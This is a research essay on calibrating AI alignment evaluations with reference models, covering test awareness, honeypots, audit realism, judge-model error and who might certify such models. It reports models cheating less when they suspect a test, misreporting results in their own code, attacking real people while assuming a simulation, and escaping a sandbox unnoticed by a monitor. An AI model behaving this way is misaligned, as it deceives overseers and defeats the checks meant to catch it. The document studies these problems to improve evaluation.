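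It is not obvious whether test awareness makes a model behave better or worse. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes cases where the model never mentioned a test but internally treated the situation as one and behaved well. In other cases it apparently believed that the environment was fake and that the test was whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. These examples come from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they do not show how common either reaction is. They also rely on an AI system to translate activations into words, and that system is itself a detector that could be wrong.

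Tests can make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it the test's objective had a large one, and a wrong objective shifted the results in the opposite direction from the right one. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective, so the tests may have partly measured how well a model guessed their purpose.

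It can be hard to separate good behaviour from test awareness. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or test awareness explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

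### Why the reference has to react too

In a small experiment relevant to calibration, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in a honeypot, a situation built to tempt a model into cheating. In half of the comparison, the prompt opened by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line made a large difference to Fable 5.2 but little or none to its predecessor. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

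Suppose a laboratory's test consists of ten independent runs in this honeypot, with a grader that makes no mistakes. The last two columns give the chance that the test catches the model cheating at least once:

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line | Caught without the line | Caught with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
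| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 98% | 52% |

A laboratory that calibrated this test on a reference model like Fable 5.1 would conclude that the test almost never misses. On Fable 5.2, the same test would miss about half the time if the model were told what the test was for. More runs on the reference model would not reveal the problem, because that model's rate barely changes. The laboratory also can't treat 34% as Fable 5.2's rate in real use, since the model may still recognise the honeypot as a test without the extra line.

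The makers of a reference model could plant a reaction to apparent oversight as well as the fault. Kane and colleagues' matched pairs already include models that misbehave only when the system prompt says that nobody will review the responses. A certificate for such a model would need two expression rates, one for prompts with this statement and one for prompts without it. An evaluator could then check whether a test brings out the higher rate.

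However, these models react to one explicit sentence, whereas a real model may react to many small cues, such as an implausible company name or a codebase with no history. An evaluator could remove the planted sentence, get the expected result on the reference, and still reveal the test to a real model through another cue. A more useful set would include references that react to different cues, and the evaluator would set some of these references aside while designing the test.

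Reference models may also fall behind the models they stand for. In one of AISI's tests, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, 凤凰网科技 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version without its safeguards and left out the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so the 45% measures skill at evasion more than willingness to try. Even so, a monitor's miss rate on an older reference model would be much too low for Mythos 5.2. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by the AISI team that ran the test, reports that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than the team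 expected.

Anthropic had a similar experience with its training environments. It had used older models to check them for opportunities to cheat, but those models missed loopholes that later ones found. A certificate's expiry date should therefore depend partly on how far newer models have advanced, even if the reference model has not changed.

### Making the test harder to recognise

Evaluators can also make the test more realistic. Petri, Anthropic's auditing agent, normally generates the system prompts, tools and code for its audits, and a capable model may detect that they are artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri a collection of real system prompts, tools and code to use or adapt.

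They measured the effect with a realism win rate. A judge model receives one transcript of an audit and one of real use, and must pick out the audit. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so a judge that could not tell them apart would give a rate of about 50%. The study ran ten audits in each of five scenarios and compared them with 25 of Kissane's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In every scenario, the model was told to fix a program that could not pass its tests, and not to change the tests. The average win rate was 4.6% for ordinary Petri and 32.8% with the real material.

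The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often the audited model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more, but the error bars were large. Perhaps neither model adjusts its behaviour much to a test of this kind. Or a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain of its situation, and at a win rate of 32.8% the audits still contain plenty of clues. The study led to a new option in Petri but gave no reason to revise the cheating rates from earlier audits.

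Real material also helped less when the task itself looked suspicious. In a scenario where a model learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero with the real material. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%. Part of the reason is that some real conversations also look like tests. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of genuine transcripts, it tended to pick those with harmful requests as the tests. A realistic audit of harmful behaviour may therefore never reach a 50% win rate.

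A reference scheme would benefit from reporting the win rate alongside a detector's score. Two laboratories could get the same result on a reference model that ignores testing, even if one of them runs a test that any capable model would recognise as one. The win rate would show this difference, but it depends on the judge and would not show how a given model reacts to what it notices.

### When one judge grades everything

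Language models grade most of the tests described so far, and the same judge often grades both sides of a comparison. Suppose a reference model shows its planted behaviour in 50% of responses, but the makers' judge misses 30% of instances and raises no false alarms. The certificate will list a rate of 35%. A second laboratory that uses the same judge will also get 35% and conclude that its test is accurate. A third laboratory with an accurate judge will get 50% and seem to overestimate the rate by 15 percentage points. If it adjusts its judge to match the certificate, it will introduce an error that the certificate was meant to help it find.

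The standard statistics for agreement do not reveal this. Cohen's kappa, which NIST includes in its catalogue of AI metrics, corrects the agreement between two graders for chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Imagine that 20 of 100 responses are deceptive, and that two judge models catch the same 12 and miss the same 8. Their kappa is 1, the highest possible value, although each has a sensitivity of only 60%. If a careful human panel labelled all 100 responses correctly, each judge's kappa with the panel would be about 0.71. Two judges from the same developer may well share blind spots in this way, because they have learned from similar data.

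Anthropic's main audit of Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on one judge. The company ran about 4,100 investigations of each model, based on roughly 2,100 scenarios. Mythos 5, an earlier model, carried out the investigations together with a variant of itself, and Mythos 5 also scored the results on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic says that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, partly because the choice of scenarios affects the absolute values. Comparison also cancels the judge's errors, but only those it makes equally often for every model. If a new model hides its mistakes in a style that the judge does not recognise, it will appear to have improved.

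Developers do check automated judges for one kind of error, favouritism. Anthropic had Claude models grade the same bad transcripts twice, once told that Claude had produced them and once told that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points more lenient on a ten-point scale when told that the author was Claude. That bias is small, but the experiment measures only the effect of the label, so a judge that overlooked the same kind of lie both times would show no bias.

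For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself as investigators and judges. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of that model's system card, reports consistent trends and no sign of self-favouring. This suggests that the choice between the two models mattered little, but because both are versions of Claude, it is weaker evidence that either judged correctly. A judge's error rate against careful human labels would be more informative, and neither of these checks provides one.

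Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 judge the same coding audits, and the two differed greatly in how well they could tell an audit from real use. Which model was being audited made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro was also less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mistake real harmful conversations for tests. The 32.8% therefore depends on the judge as much as on the audits.

Some judges are designed to miss more cases than they wrongly flag. Anthropic's classifier for models that lie about their own work flags only clear-cut cases. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes in the environments that model shared with earlier ones. That figure can be used to track a trend, but the true rate of false reports could be much higher. Anthropic also found that model-based classifiers often could not tell whether an action in a computer-use task counted as cheating.

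People also make grading mistakes. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and at first took the marks for false positives, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. People who label runs for a reference set should therefore check the model's actions as well as its account of them.

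Automated judges also change over time. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's ability to carry out a harmful side task unnoticed, it replaced the monitor with a newer model, Opus 4.8, and reran the comparison models. The results compare all the models on equal terms, but they do not isolate the effect of the new monitor because Anthropic also changed the attackers' prompts.

The makers of a reference model could do this more easily, because a transcript is not used up when someone measures it. They could keep every response used for a certificate and have the old and new judges grade the same responses, so that any difference would come from the judges alone. If the judge is an open model, they can also distribute it with the reference model and identify its exact version with a hash. A script that counts a fixed word, like the one for the fictitious RM-1, avoids the problem, but few behaviours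 that worry developers can be counted so easily.

### Published models and sealed ones

Whoever keeps the reference models has to decide how much to release. Outside researchers can check a published model, but they can also tune their tools to it. The papers, transcripts and lists of planted behaviours can also end up in the training data of later models, and an AI auditor trained on that text might recognise a reference model without investigating it. The AuditBench models are easy to recognise because their standard system prompt calls them PRISM-4.

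The scoring rule makes memorisation a bigger problem. An agent gets ten guesses at 14 behaviours, so one that had memorised the AuditBench list could guess at random and succeed in 10/14, or 71%, of audits without asking any questions. None of the tools in the original study did that well overall. A newer agent that scored 70% might be a better investigator, or it might only have memorised the list. To find out, evaluators could give the agent models with new behaviours, made by the same recipes, or ask it for guesses before it had seen the model.

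Tuning can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector on the same ten bad models, and each version catches only half of such models on average. If the versions' results are independent, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one version catches eight or more of the ten. A team that published only its best version would then report a sensitivity of at least 80%. Versions of one detector tend to succeed and fail together, which lowers the chance, but teams often try far more than 20. Every group that uses a public set adds to the number of attempts.

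A sealed set prevents most of this, and NIST has already used one to score detectors in the TrojAI programme. However, outsiders have to trust the labels. Public access helped expose faults in the AuditBench collection, such as the Qwen-based models that mentioned their fictional maker unprompted. In a sealed set, such models could have kept producing misleading detector scores for years.

The issuer could combine the two approaches by publishing one set of models for development and keeping another, made in the same way, for official tests. NIST's catalogue describes a similar arrangement for ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark with public tasks and private ones for official evaluations. When it sealed a set, the issuer could publish hashes of the weights, triggers and certificates, so that nobody could later change a label undetected. Independent inspectors could examine the sealed models under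 confidentiality. After a year or two, the issuer could release the old set and replace it. Outsiders could then check whether the earlier scores had rested on sound models, although each new set would need its own measurements and commutability test.

### Who could issue them

NIST has the most relevant experience, since it certifies physical materials and has also managed thousands of models with known backdoors. Its current public work on measuring AI is less ambitious. Its Metrology Center for AI is an online catalogue of metrics and measurement methods. Anyone can propose an entry by submitting a file that describes one metric or method, and NIST publishes the submission with its review. NIST states that listing a method does not mean that it endorses or has validated it, whereas the issuer of a certificate has to vouch for the certified value.

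NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The department made it the government's main contact with AI companies for testing and research, with an emphasis on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre would benefit from reliable tests, but that remit does not include certifying reference models for alignment evaluations.

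AISI is closer to the subject. It independently tests leading systems before and after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Its researchers made the locked and benign models for the game on hidden abilities, so they know how to build candidate references. But if AISI also issued the references, it would be certifying the standard for its own tests. A separate issuer could use AISI's models and expertise without that conflict of interest.

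A national metrology institute would be a natural choice. Duncan, in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, makes the case for bodies such as the UK's National Physical Laboratory, where the author works. They are independent of AI companies, specialise in traceability and uncertainty, and already cooperate internationally. Duncan, writing before March 2025, suggests that they could become a central resource for testing AI and produce quality-assured benchmark datasets, but the proposal does not cover models with planted faults. The institutes would also have to hire or borrow people who can train such models and recognise a damaged one.

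A private or university laboratory could also issue references under ISO 17034, the international standard for the competence of reference material producers. An accreditation body would examine how the laboratory shows that its material is uniform and stable, how it assigns values and how it writes certificates. Uniformity would be easy to show, since copies of a file are identical. Assessors would find it harder to judge whether the laboratory's prompts, judge model and checks for side effects were adequate, because the field has no settled practice to compare them with. Accreditation would still be useful for trigger responses and password-locked abilities, where competent procedures are easier to describe. But because it concerns how a producer works, it would not make a label such as "scheming" any more defensible.

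### Joint tests between institutes

Laboratories usually check whether their results agree by measuring the same samples, as seven did with the cytomegalovirus panels. The nearest equivalent for AI is a series of joint testing exercises by the international network of government AI institutes, which first met in November 2024. AISI has also made bilateral agreements that might lead to similar comparisons, including one in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on best practice in evaluation.

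In the network's first exercise, testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and a tendency to invent things that were not in a text it had been given. The second, in 2025, tested two models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, and used both a judge model and human graders. The third, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in the problems of running such tests than in how the models scored.

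Different testers worked on shared questions in these exercises, but much more than the laboratory varied. In the second, the language and the human graders changed together, so a higher rate of unsafe answers in one language could come from the model, the translation or stricter graders. The third used a mixture of models and tasks. More importantly, nobody knew the correct result beforehand. If two institutes disagreed, they could look for differences in their methods, but they could not tell from the results alone which of them was wrong.

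A reference model would supply the missing value. Chemists often score a laboratory in such a comparison with

*E*<sub>n</sub> = (*x* − *X*)/√(*U*<sub>x</sub>² + *U*<sub>X</sub>²),

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the certified value, and the two *U*s are their uncertainties at 95% confidence. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. Suppose an institute runs RM-1 on 500 prompts from the certified list and finds the planted behaviour in 79% of responses. Its own uncertainty is about 3.6 points, the same as the certificate's, so its score is (79 − 88)/√(3.6² + 3.6²), or about −1.8. It has a discrepancy to explain.

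The organiser could help an institute find the cause of an undercount by sending every institute a fixed set of transcripts to grade as well as the model to run. If the institute grades the transcripts correctly but gets too low a rate from the model, the likely cause is its software or settings. If it also undercounts on the transcripts, the problem is at least partly in its judge. Adding a few benign models would catch an institute that reports faults in every model, and the organiser could leave all the models unlabelled until every result was in.
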